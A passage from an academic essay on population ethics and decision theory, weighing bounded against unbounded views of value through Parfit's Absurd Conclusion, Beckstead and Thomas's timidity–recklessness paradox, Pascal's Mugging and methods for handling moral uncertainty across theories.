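2. The quantity of happiness matters too, but within any period its value has an upper limit. With billions of people alive today, the world has for practical purposes reached that limit.
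3. The badness of suffering has no limit. Parfit compares a hell in which ten people suffer agony for fifty years with one in which ten million people suffer it for fifty years minus a day. The second hell is clearly worse. To deny this, one would have to say that beyond some point it is not bad at all if more people are in agony, which Parfit finds much harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion.
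4. Even excellent lives contain some intense suffering. If all of it counts, a large enough population of people far better off than we are would be worse than ten billion people with lives like ours. Parfit calls this the Ridiculous Conclusion.
5. To avoid it, one can say that suffering in an additional life makes the outcome worse only if that life is not worth living. Happiness in the same life otherwise compensates for it.
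6. Now suppose that one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life worse than nothing, while nearly everyone else has a far better life than people today. As this population grows within a single century, the value of its happiness stays at the limit, but the uncompensated suffering keeps growing. If the population is large enough, it would be better if nobody existed.
7. Suppose instead that the same people live in different centuries, ten billion at a time. The happiness in each century then greatly outweighs the suffering of one person, so this history is very good.

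The Absurd Conclusion is that the same number of lives, of the same quality, would be very bad if lived in one century and very good if spread over many. Suppose that the happiness in a century is worth at most 1, that ten billion people are enough to reach that limit, and that each wretched life subtracts 0.001. If 10,000 groups of ten billion, each including one wretched life, live in separate centuries, each century is worth 0.999 and the history as a whole 9,990. If they all live in the same century, that century is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

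Parfit also considers the reply that people in the overcrowded century should exist for the sake of those who come after them. This reply fails if every later century is just as crowded, because each would also be bad, and it would be better if there were no future people. A limit on happiness without a limit on suffering thus led Parfit to the same pull towards extinction that Forethought describes, but his case requires only a huge population and a little bad luck, with no risk of a dystopia.

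The contrast between one century and many depends on a separate limit for each period. The bounded views that count against MacAskill's gamble put a single ceiling on the whole future, so it makes no difference when people live. But step 6 still applies if these views aggregate goods and bads separately and set no lower bound. Suppose that one person in ten billion has a wretched life, as bad as an ordinary life in the eutopia is good. In common-sense eutopia, these lives subtract one ten-billionth of a unit from a value of about 0.5. In a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars, they add up to a trillion eutopias' worth of misery, which gives the future a value of about minus a trillion.

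The objection therefore barely affects the value of the secure future but implies that the vast successor would be a catastrophe. A defender of the secure future may welcome this result, but the typical person's life and the rate of misfortune are the same in both civilisations. If the smaller civilisation is good, it is hard to see how a larger one of the same kind could be a catastrophe.

Parfit rejected a limit on the value of happiness because he could not accept a limit on the badness of suffering. He considered a "Valueless Level", below which extra lives add nothing to the value of an outcome even if they are worth living. Above that level, extra lives can add value without limit. He also considered a "Lexical View", on which no number of mediocre lives is as valuable as one blissful life. Parfit found faults in both. With a Valueless Level, a future with enough wretched people is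 worse than no future, even if each of them is accompanied by ten billion others whose good lives fall just short of the level. A vast population just above the level can also be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, which is a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion. The Lexical View has similar implications.

Neither replacement gives a reason to refuse MacAskill's gamble. People in common-sense eutopia have superb lives, which would presumably be above the Valueless Level and count as blissful. If each additional life of that kind adds the same amount of value, a eutopia 20 times as large is 20 times as good, and p* returns to 5%.

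### The price of a workable combination

Combining joint aggregation with a low ceiling and a deep lower bound lets someone keep the secure future without concluding that extinction is better, or that a vast and almost wholly happy civilisation is a disaster. The ceiling must also apply to the difference humanity makes, because otherwise a large amount of background value would make the view nearly linear.

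Suppose the ceiling is 1, the lower bound is −1,000 and 1% of each civilisation's resources go to bads. The secure future is then worth about 0.49. One wretched life in ten billion makes no noticeable difference at any scale. If the secure future could go wrong only within the solar system, and its worst outcome is a dystopia of size 1, it is better than extinction as long as the chance of that dystopia is below about a third. A gamble on all the stars with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of extinction is worth 0.6, more than the secure future. But if the chance of extinction is instead 39.9%, and the other 0.1% is a chance of a dystopia across all the stars, the gamble's value falls to about −0.4. On this view, the possibility of vast suffering is a stronger reason for caution than the ceiling on goods.

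Scale-tipping remains a problem, and suffering still hardly matters in a civilisation close to the ceiling. Further suffering also counts for little in worlds that already contain thousands of eutopias' worth of it. A defender can reply that these problems arise only at scales where intuition is unreliable, which is how *The Saturation View* defends a deep lower bound. That reply fits poorly with the case for a low ceiling, which rests on intuitions about civilisations of the same size. Someone who trusts the intuition that 10^22 stars of happiness are not much better than one has little reason to dismiss the intuition that 10^22 stars of torment are far worse than a few thousand.

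## The costs of refusing very good gambles, and of accepting them

A ceiling on value justifies refusing long shots, but it also justifies refusing some gambles that almost anyone would want to take, with excellent odds and enormous prizes. Beckstead and Thomas treat these refusals as serious evidence against bounded value, but they find problems with unbounded value that are about as bad.

### The devil's deals

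The main example in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" is a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that is good for 10 years but works with probability 0.999. Each further trade also multiplies the happy years by 10 and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

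Each ticket looks better than the one before, yet the last looks far worse than the first. The same puzzle arises if the prizes are civilisations and the first ticket guarantees one common-sense eutopia. Someone who values n eutopias at n/(n + 1) accepts three trades and refuses the fourth, which would raise the prize from 1,000 eutopias to 10,000 for an extra 0.1% risk. Someone whose value function is the square root of n accepts all 50,000 trades. Someone with a logarithmic value function stops after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of success, but the devil can tempt them to continue by squaring the prize each time, which roughly doubles its value to them.

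### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects must have at least one of three unattractive properties.

- **Timidity.** However strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there is a case in which some prize with probability p is no worse than any prize whatever with a slightly lower probability q.
- **Recklessness.** For any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of it with that probability is better than the sure good.
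- **Non-transitivity.** There are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then for some definition of a slight drop, say 0.1%, a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for the drop.
2. Start with any good for certain. A 99.9% chance of some larger prize is better, a 99.8% chance of a still larger one is better again, and so on.
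3. After enough trades, the probability falls to any positive level one likes.
4. If the theory is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. The theory is therefore reckless.

Expected value theory ranks prospects by number, so its rankings are transitive. That leaves timidity or recklessness, and the theory is timid exactly when value is bounded. Suppose c is the lowest value that no outcome exceeds. Some outcome is worth at least 0.999c, and a 99.9% chance of anything else is worth no more than that, so no prize can make up for a drop from certainty to 99.9%. The same reasoning works for any drop, however small. If value has no ceiling, then for any fall in probability from p to q, some prize is worth more than p/q times as much as the original, which is enough to compensate.

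Philosophers often build similar sequences by trading the quality of a good against its quantity. One can resist those sequences by claiming that two of the goods differ in kind, as a blissful life might differ from a mediocre one. This reply is harder to make about the devil's deals, because there is no natural boundary between high and low probabilities. The other way to resist is to give up transitivity, but a person who prefers each ticket to the previous one, and the first to the last, could pay for a series of trades that returns them to their original ticket. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it fair to take their paradox as some evidence for doing so.

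### Excellent gambles that a ceiling rules out

A believer in bounded value might say that even a slight fall in the chance of an enormous good is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas respond with the example of a raffle. Suppose we accept the timid verdict that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. In the raffle, there is a 10% chance that the golden ticket is drawn and a machine saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 but has a 1% failure rate, and when it fails it still saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each machine almost certainly saves ten times as many people as the last, and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10^1003 lives or, if it fails, nobody. If every improvement is worthwhile, this 9.9% chance of saving a vast number is better than the original 10% chance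 of saving 1,000, contrary to the timid verdict.

If the gambles involve eutopias instead of lives, someone who values n eutopias at n/(n + 1) rejects the sixth improvement. It offers a 9.9% chance of having a billion eutopias instead of 100 million, and a 0.1% chance of having 994 instead of 995. For this person, losing one eutopia outweighs gaining 900 million, even though the gain is 99 times as likely. This is harder to accept than the original refusal, because the possible loss is both small and improbable.

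The next example is a coin toss between a very long happy life and a short period of misery:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 happy years are already close enough to the ceiling, the other 10^80 or so add less value than one second of misery subtracts, so A is better. Whether they are close enough depends on the curve. If x happy years have the value x/(x + 100), and misery counts at the same rate as the first happy years, the extra second makes A better only when A offers more than about 300 billion happy years. But any bounded function has some number of years at which the extra second makes A better.

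Because the odds here are even, nobody can defend choosing A by saying that people should ignore tiny probabilities. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes the reverse problem for views that also limit how bad an outcome can be. A coin toss brings many unhappy lives on heads and a lollipop for one person on tails. Such a view can favour adding vastly more unhappy lives on heads if a second person also gets a lollipop on tails.

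### Long shots that a ceiling encourages

Bounded value also favours some bets on remote possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a Utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was just as excellent in the past. They cannot quite rule out the conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a past as bad as our own world. The Utopians can give a modest benefit to everyone alive if the official history is true, or a similar benefit to only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true.

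Suppose the official history contains 1,000 eutopias' worth of wellbeing, while in the conspiracy theory happiness and suffering cancel out. The first option adds a tenth of a eutopia, but only if the official history is true, and the second adds a thousandth, but only if the conspiracy theory is true. On a linear view, the second is better only if the conspiracy theory has a probability above 99%. If n eutopias have a value of n/(n + 1), a probability of about 1 in 10,000 is enough, because benefits count about a million times more in a world that starts at zero. As with distant galaxies, the ranking depends on lives that nobody can now affect. Beckstead and Thomas object both to the attention that an unlikely theory receives and to how little it then matters to benefit everyone alive.

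Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, finds a related problem in choices where a very good future is already likely. Suppose humanity will have a future worth 1,000 eutopias unless it goes extinct, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Humanity can either reduce that risk or gain one more eutopia, which would exist even if the rest of the future were lost. On a linear view, removing the whole risk is worth only a tenth of a eutopia, so the extra eutopia is better. If n eutopias have value n/(n + 1), cutting the risk by slightly more than half is better than gaining the extra eutopia. This is because the future is almost certain to be near the upper bound on value, where another eutopia adds almost nothing.

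Tarsney also proves that no consistent theory can always prefer a sure improvement to a sufficiently small shift in probability. Imagine 1,000 equally likely states of the world, each with 1,001 units of some good. At each step, every state gains one unit, and one state, a different one each time, loses 1,001. Each step therefore combines a sure improvement with a 0.1% chance of a large loss. Someone who always favours the sure improvement accepts all 1,000 steps. Every state has then gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so they are certain to end up with 1,000 units, which is worse than the 1,001 they started with.

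This result weakens the claim that a ceiling on value protects people from betting on small probabilities, but it does not count against refusing MacAskill's gamble, which replaces a certainty with a 90% risk of extinction. Tarsney suggests that those who dislike long-shot bets should allow preferences to be incomplete, so that a person need not rank the sure improvement above or below the small shift.

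### Where extra value stops mattering

A defender of bounded value can reply that extra goods should stop mattering once the numbers are large enough. This is implausible at 1,000 lives, but the same raffle can be set up with far larger numbers, and refusing it is then easier to accept. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to stop trading with the devil at some point already believes that a further tenfold increase may not be worth a 0.1% risk. The Utopia case also looks less strange if the aim is to help where good things are scarce, which few people would think foolish in itself.

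This is a fair defence of having some ceiling, but it helps less with a ceiling low enough to justify choosing the secure human future. Someone who refuses MacAskill's 10% gamble, and so has a k below 18 on the function n/(n + k), must stop trading with the devil by the time the prize reaches 100,000 eutopias, and refuse to accept an extra 0.1% risk for a million. If they find that refusal unreasonable and raise k to 10^12, they can continue until the prize is 10^15 eutopias, but they must then also accept MacAskill's gamble.

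Tarsney considers a stricter version, on which extra value eventually adds no utility. For example, every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives might have the same maximum utility. Common-sense eutopia contains millions of times as many lives, so it would already have maximum utility, and no risk would be worth taking for anything larger. But someone who holds this view must be indifferent between two guaranteed outcomes above the threshold, even when they admit that one is better. Tarsney finds this implausible, and avoiding a few strange gambles is a weak reason to accept it.

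### Gambles that are better for each person

Even without a ceiling, a concave value function can also reject a gamble that is better for everyone concerned. Suppose 100 people face a choice that affects nobody else. Either each of them gets a welfare of 4.9 for certain, or a single coin toss gives all of them 10 on heads and 0 on tails. The toss gives each person an expected welfare of 5, so it is better for every one of them if higher expected welfare is better for a person.

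| Measure | Sure thing | Shared coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare of each person | 4.9 | 5 |
| Expected total welfare | 490 | 500 |
| Expected square root of total welfare | 22.1 | 15.8 |

Someone who measures value by the square root of total welfare therefore chooses what is worse for everyone. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle in Harsanyi's theorem that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

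The theorem explains the conflict, because it makes the general good a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the square root of a sum is not a weighted sum. Someone who uses the square root must therefore reject ex ante Pareto or deny that people's utility is proportional to their welfare. The second option removes the conflict in this example. If each person's utility is the square root of their own welfare, their expected utility is 2.21 from the sure thing and 1.58 from the toss, so the sure thing is better for everyone.

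Kosonen's result rules out that escape for bounded views. It applies to views that combine an additive axiology, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, with a bounded utility function for ranking prospects, as MacAskill and Assadi's bounded total utilitarianism does. The example of the 100 people assumes that each person's good is risk-neutral about welfare, but Kosonen shows that the conflict arises whatever attitude to risk is correct for individuals. This result requires utility to be bounded, which the example does not.

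Suppose Alice can have a welfare of 1 for certain, or an even chance of 4 or 0.5. If the function n/(n + 1) measures both her own good and the general good, and nobody else exists, the gamble is better both for her and overall, with an expected value of 0.57 against 0.5. Now add other people, whose total welfare is 1,000 if the gamble would win and 0 if it would lose, whichever she chooses. Her possible gain now adds almost nothing to the value of the world, because that value would already be close to its maximum of 1, while her possible loss matters as much as before. The sure thing is now better overall, at 0.75 against 0.67, although the gamble is still better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

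A general argument applies to every attitude to risk. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's welfare by one unit, and the amount of welfare other people have can vary.

- If the gamble is at least as good overall as leaving things alone whatever the others have, each further unit of total welfare must add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility has no upper limit.
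- If the gamble is never better overall than leaving things alone, utility has no lower limit.

With limits in both directions, the overall ranking must favour the gamble in some cases and oppose it in others, depending on other people's welfare. The ranking for Alice is the same in every case, so the overall ranking must sometimes conflict with it.

Kosonen notes that average utilitarianism avoids the conflict because an average of bounded individual utilities is already bounded. A variable value view without a ceiling on quality also gives the right answer for the 100 people, since the population is the same in every outcome. But refusing a gamble on much better lives requires such a ceiling, and the ceiling brings the conflict back. If average welfare w contributes w/(w + 10), the sure thing again has the higher value, 0.33 against 0.25 before multiplying by the function of population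 size.

A defender might welcome some conflict of this kind. Anyone who thinks a 10% risk of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population already believes that a disaster can be worse when it is shared, even if each person's chance of dying is the same. This explains some aversion to a single coin toss for 100 people, but not Alice's case, where the risk falls on her alone.

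Refusing MacAskill's gamble does not violate ex ante Pareto, because most of the people who would benefit will exist only if the gamble succeeds, and those already living in common-sense eutopia would risk death for little personal gain. The examples therefore count against the value function that supports the refusal, not against the refusal itself.

### The price of having no ceiling

Someone who believes value is unbounded must accept recklessness, even when it means giving up a guarantee of hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness for all sentient life on Earth. In Tarsney's example, the alternative to that guarantee is a 1 in 10^100 chance of an even better future, with instant annihilation otherwise. Most people would keep the guarantee no matter how good that future might be.

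Kosonen retells Bostrom's story of Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises to help quadrillions of orphans in another dimension if Pascal hands over ten livres. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying. But if value has no ceiling and Pascal thinks there is some small chance the stranger can help any number of orphans, a large enough promise always justifies paying. A ceiling limits what Pascal should pay, but that limit is still high if the ceiling is on the scale of a eutopia. If common-sense eutopia contains 5 × 10^18 lives and the function is n/(n + 1), then in a world that starts near zero, a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the ceiling is worth as much as 5 million eutopian lives.

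Beckstead and Thomas think that intuitions against recklessness may be partly mistaken, because people cannot picture very large payoffs and because, in real life, anyone offered a bet with such payoffs should wonder about fraud or their own sanity. Beckstead and Thomas's more formal objections do not rely on these intuitions.

A reckless theory that is transitive must violate one of two dominance principles that are hard to deny. The first is that A is at least as good as B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens. The second is that A is better than B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. On a reckless theory, a 1/2 chance of some prize x₁ is better than some starting good x₀, a 1/4 chance of some prize x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A generalised St. Petersburg gamble offers x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8,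 and so on. By the first principle, this gamble is at least as good as the 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁, so by transitivity the gamble is better than x₁. In the same way, it is better than x₂, x₃ and every other prize it can pay. By the second principle, the gamble is then better than itself, which is impossible.

The construction does not assume expected utility theory, so risk-weighted theories with unbounded utility are equally vulnerable. Bounded expected value theory avoids the problem because no such sequence of prizes exists. In Kosonen's example of how someone could exploit the problem, a person owns a St. Petersburg gamble whose every prize includes one extra happy life. Whatever prize they win, they will then want to trade it and $100 for a new gamble without the extra life. Knowing this, they should pay $50 beforehand to prevent the later offer. They have then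 paid to keep the original gamble, which they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Unbounded value also violates continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble that yields either A or C is worse than B. But if A has infinite expected value, even the smallest chance of A makes the gamble better than any finite B. Bounded value is therefore the orthodox position in decision theory, though it looks odd in ethics. Russell still finds the overall dispute unstable, because plausible general principles count against recklessness while restricted versions of the same principles support it.

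Recklessness leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than common-sense eutopia for certain, then so is the same chance of an infinite prize, since the infinite prize is better than the finite one. The argument works for every probability above zero and every finite good. With one more plausible assumption, any increase in the chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite consideration.

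In practice, this might change less than it seems to. A flourishing civilisation is probably better placed to find an infinite good if one exists, so the best policy for finite purposes may also be the best overall. But the reasons for that policy would be bizarre. The main point of preventing climate change, for example, would be to give later generations a slightly better chance of infinite value rather than to spare them harm. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a finite utopia or spend their resources looking for infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will keep looking, with less and less hope, unless they become completely certain that there is nothing to find.

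The limits of the reachable universe only partly answer these objections. If no civilisation can exceed 10^22 eutopias, a St. Petersburg gamble that starts at two eutopias and doubles the prize with each toss must stop after about 73 tosses. Its expected value is then only about 73 eutopias, which is not paradoxical. But physicists have not ruled out an infinite universe, and someone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe without such limits still has to decide how much weight to give that possibility.

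### Whether the succession gamble needs a ceiling

The most troubling results on both sides involve near-certainties, tiny probabilities or unlimited prizes. A choice between a secure human future and a vast successor might have odds of 10% or 50%, and its prize cannot exceed what the reachable universe can hold. An unbounded value function that grows very slowly may therefore be enough to justify refusing the gamble. The table adds one such function, log(1 + log(1 + n)), to the earlier ones. The first two gambles in the table give up a certain common-sense eutopia and end in extinction if they fail. The last is the devil's fourth trade, which replaces a certain 1,000 eutopias with a 99.9% chance of 10,000.

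| Value function | 10% chance of size 20 | 10% chance of size 10^22 | Devil's fourth trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| √n | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| log(1 + n) | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| log(1 + log(1 + n)) | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| n/(n + 1) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

For a eutopia 20 times the size, ordinary concavity is enough to justify refusing the gamble. The devil's argument also has much less force here. If each trade cuts the chance of success by 0.1% of its current value, it takes about 2,300 trades to get from certainty to a 10% chance. If the prize grows from 1 to 20 eutopias by the same proportion each time, each trade enlarges it by only 0.13%, rather than tenfold. Refusing to risk extinction for a gain that small is not obviously unreasonable.

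A 10% chance of filling 10^22 stars is harder to refuse. If the prize grows evenly to that size over the same 2,300 trades, each trade enlarges it by about 2.2%, and someone with logarithmic value accepts the gamble as a whole. Someone with doubly logarithmic value refuses, because their break-even probability is 13%. They would accept a 10% chance only if the prize exceeded 10^83 eutopias, so they are reckless in principle, but only about civilisations that could never fit in the reachable universe. They would also choose 10^80 happy years over 10^10 in the coin toss, because the extra years still add far more value than a second of misery takes away.

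The double logarithm still has some of these costs. It has no upper limit, so a St. Petersburg gamble with fast-growing prizes still breaks the dominance principles, and it is concave in total welfare, so it still conflicts with the interests of the 100 people. It is also contrived, and nobody has given an independent reason to think that value grows so slowly. If the gamble has a 50% chance of success, the double logarithm no longer justifies refusing even the eutopia 20 times the size, because its break-even probability for that eutopia is 38%. The function n/(n + 1) still justifies refusing it, because its break-even probability is 52.5%. A ceiling is needed only for the stronger claim that no successor, however large, could justify a gamble at the odds on offer.

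## Deciding while unsure whether value is bounded

Bounded and unbounded views of value both have problems serious enough that a reasonable person could be unsure which to accept. Suppose someone is 90% confident that value has a low ceiling and gives the other 10% to the linear view. On the most prominent method for handling moral uncertainty, they may still have to gamble the secure human future if the possible successor is vast enough, even though the theory they think more likely favours keeping it.

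### How the theory with the most at stake takes over

The method treats uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts. It multiplies an option's value on each theory by the person's credence in that theory (how probable they think it is), then adds the results to get the option's expected moral value. The table uses the linear function n and the bounded function n/(n + 1), which give almost the same value to very small civilisations. It assumes for now that the two functions share a scale. A failed gamble ends in extinction.

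| Option | Linear view, 10% credence | Bounded view, 90% credence | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense eutopia for certain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10% chance of size 20 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.29 |
| 10% chance of size 10^22 | 10^21 | 0.1 | about 10^20 |

This person refuses the gamble on 20 eutopias, but would accept it if their credence in the linear view were above 29%. The gamble on all the stars loses 0.4 on the bounded view and gains about 10^21 on the linear view, so they should refuse it only if their credence in the linear view is below about 4 in 10^22.

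Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* shows that for any credence in the total view above zero, some population is large enough for that view to determine the ranking of the options. The paper compares the total view with average and variable value views, and with person-affecting views, on which only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, matter. One case adds a person whose life is good but below average. The larger the existing population, the less this person changes the average, so the loss on average and variable value views shrinks towards zero, while the gain on the total view stays the same. The other cases involve a risk of extinction and the settlement of other planets. In these cases, as the possible future population grows, the difference in value between the options grows without limit on the total view but stays below some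 fixed amount on any view that disagrees with it.

Someone who is unsure whether the total or the average view is correct therefore follows the total view when the population is large, unlike variable value views, which behave more like the average view at that size.

Strictly speaking, the dominant theory is usually a critical-level view. A person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α ranks options as if they had 50% credence in a single view with critical level α/5. If the welfare of lives in a successor civilisation fell below α/5, the same arithmetic would count heavily against creating them.

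Greaves and Ord also check whether real populations are large enough for the total view to prevail. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, and that people today can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if each gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. On the total view, the sacrifice loses the equivalent of 7 million lives and saves an expected 700 million. On a person-affecting view, only the loss matters. The total view therefore prevails if someone's credence in it is more than about 1% of their credence in person-affecting views. For a project that settles 100,000 planets and lowers present people's quality of life by a tenth for a century, a credence of 1 in 100 million is enough. Both estimates assume that benefits to existing people have the same value on both theories.

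The total view supports caution about extinction risks because they threaten a large future. The same reasoning supports taking MacAskill's gamble, because there the large future exists only if people take the risk.

Some readers will think these results refute the method. Greaves and Ord agree that a tiny credence in the theory that setting cats on fire is extremely good should not determine anyone's choices. But they compare their realistic cases to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the chance of a claim is below 1%. They think an honest enquirer's credence in total and critical-level views should probably be at least 1%, and that these views overturn only mild preferences in the cases they discuss. Their point about credence applies equally to MacAskill's gamble, but the point about mild preferences does not, since most people strongly prefer the sure eutopia.

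The method also implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. However good a world is, the method ranks above it some enormous population whose members' lives are barely better than the averaged critical level. Greaves and Ord consider this a stronger reason to doubt the method, but one that calls for limited repair rather than rejection.

### Any credence in a reckless theory

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result without comparing the theories' scales. They assume that each theory ranks prospects by expected utility and that the person's own preferences do too. They also assume that if every theory the person gives some credence to ranks one prospect at least as high as another, and one of them ranks it higher, the person prefers it. Harsanyi's theorem then applies, with theories in place of people. The person's utility function must be

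u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where each uᵢ is one theory's utility function and each weight αᵢ is above zero. If any of these functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, and the person is reckless.

Giving the linear view less weight only raises the prize needed to justify a gamble. Suppose it has a billionth of the weight of the bounded view, so that n eutopias have value u = n/(n + 1) + n/10^9. A 10% chance of the prize is then better than a sure eutopia if the prize exceeds about 4 billion eutopias. In a universe limited to 10^22 eutopias, the linear view's relative weight would have to be below 4 in 10^22 to rule out every gamble at those odds.

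This undermines one motive for accepting a ceiling on value, because someone who thinks value is probably bounded still faces the problems of recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas add that one could instead treat the result as an objection to using expected utility theory for moral uncertainty.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that a person cannot avoid fanaticism by dismissing every theory with enormous stakes. Any theory has "amplified" versions, which give the same verdicts for the same reasons but make everything, say, a trillion times more important. Since these versions agree on every case, it is hard to find evidence against them. Amplification could also support choosing the secure future, because a bounded theory has amplified versions too, and on some of them losing common-sense eutopia would matter more than the 10^22 stars do on the linear view.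 But an amplified linear theory could outweigh those versions, and there is no obvious way to distribute credence among them all.

A simpler approach, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one has the most credence in. Someone with 90% credence in a low ceiling would keep the eutopia. Greaves and Ord object that the result depends on how one counts theories. If the 90% is spread evenly over ten different ceilings, each has only 9%, and the linear view, with 10%, becomes the favourite. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* adds that in some sequences of choices this approach leads to a worse result according to every theory the person gives any credence to.

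### Matching the scales

Calculating expected moral value across moral theories requires a common scale, which the theories don't provide. In an example from Greaves and Ord, population A has 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. B is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view, so with equal credence in each view, B seems to have the higher expected value. But multiplying the average view's values by a million would give A the higher expected value without changing any of that view's judgements.

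Forethought uses an example to show how much the choice between two options depends on whether value is bounded. It gives a credence of one third to each of three views. On the first, value is linear. On the second, both goodness and badness are bounded, and on the third, only goodness is. Eutopia here means the best feasible future, and dystopia the worst. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

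| Outcome or option | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

If the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, we can average each row. The safety-focused option is then worth 0.53 and the upside-focused option is worth −333, which is far worse than extinction.

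Almost all of this large gap comes from the 10% chance of dystopia on the view with no lower bound, not from the ceiling on goodness. If the person drops that view and divides their credence equally between the other two, the upside-focused option wins by 0.6 to 0.41. It also wins if all three views remain but extinction replaces dystopia, because the upside-focused option is then worth 0.7 on every view.

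A ceiling on value matters more when the gamble is less likely to succeed. On this scale, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is worth 0.53 on average, so a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction needs a 53% chance of success. A 10% chance would be enough only if the combined credence in the two bounded views were below 12.5%. The person with 90% credence in a ceiling can therefore refuse under this scale, though they had to gamble on all the stars under the earlier one.

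Forethought considers several other ways to match the scales. One could assume that the gap between the worst future and extinction is the same on every view, or that the gap between the worst future and the best is. Variance matching rescales each view's values so that they are equally spread out over some fixed prior distribution of outcomes. The pairwise method matches two views using values that are plausibly the same on both. Additional bads count in full on both the linear view and the view bounded only above, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on each. Everything between extinction and the ceiling plausibly has the same value on the two bounded views. This fixes the worst future at −10,000 on the linear view, and therefore the best at 10,000.

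The next table gives the average value of each option. Numbers in different rows are not comparable. Variance matching uses an illustrative prior of 10% for the best future, 45% for common-sense utopia, 44.5% for extinction and 0.5% for the worst future.

| What the views agree about | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
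| Worst future to best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Spread of values (variance) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

Forethought likewise finds that the safety-focused option wins narrowly under variance matching and that the upside-focused option is far ahead under the pairwise method. The narrow win is fragile, because the upside-focused option wins by 0.74 to 0.63 if the prior chance of the worst future rises from 0.5% to 1% and the chance of extinction falls to match. Counterintuitively, a greater prior chance of dystopia favours the option that risks it, because the values on the view with no lower bound become more spread out. Variance matching then shrinks those values, so that view counts less against the upside-focused option.

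Under the pairwise method, the upside-focused option gains about 5,500 on the linear view and loses about 1,000 on the view with no lower bound. The safety-focused option would win if credence in the linear view were below about 8%, with the rest divided equally between the other two views. If the view with no lower bound were excluded, the safety-focused option would win only if credence in the linear view were below about 3 in 100,000.

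Forethought rejects the methods that use the best or worst feasible future to fix the scale, because they make the weight of a moral theory depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose that this raises the best feasible future from 10^13 eutopias to 10^22. If its value is fixed at 1, one extra eutopia falls from 10^-13 to 10^-22 on the linear view, while its value on a view with a low ceiling hardly changes. In a choice between 1 eutopia and 20, the linear view would then have a billionth of its former influence, although the options have not changed. It is absurd that evidence of more room for good lives should make the linear view nearly irrelevant, when it is the view that gives those lives the most value. Variance matching avoids this problem only if the prior distribution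 stays the same when astronomers revise their estimates.

Variance matching, which is meant to give equal influence to theories with equal credence, has other problems. Baker objects that it ignores how much is at stake according to each theory. A person might have equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding ethics of giving and in Dudeism, a half-joking religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should put much more effort into helping others than into bowling, but giving the two theories equal influence prevents this. Gustafsson's objection about sequences of choices also applies to variance matching.

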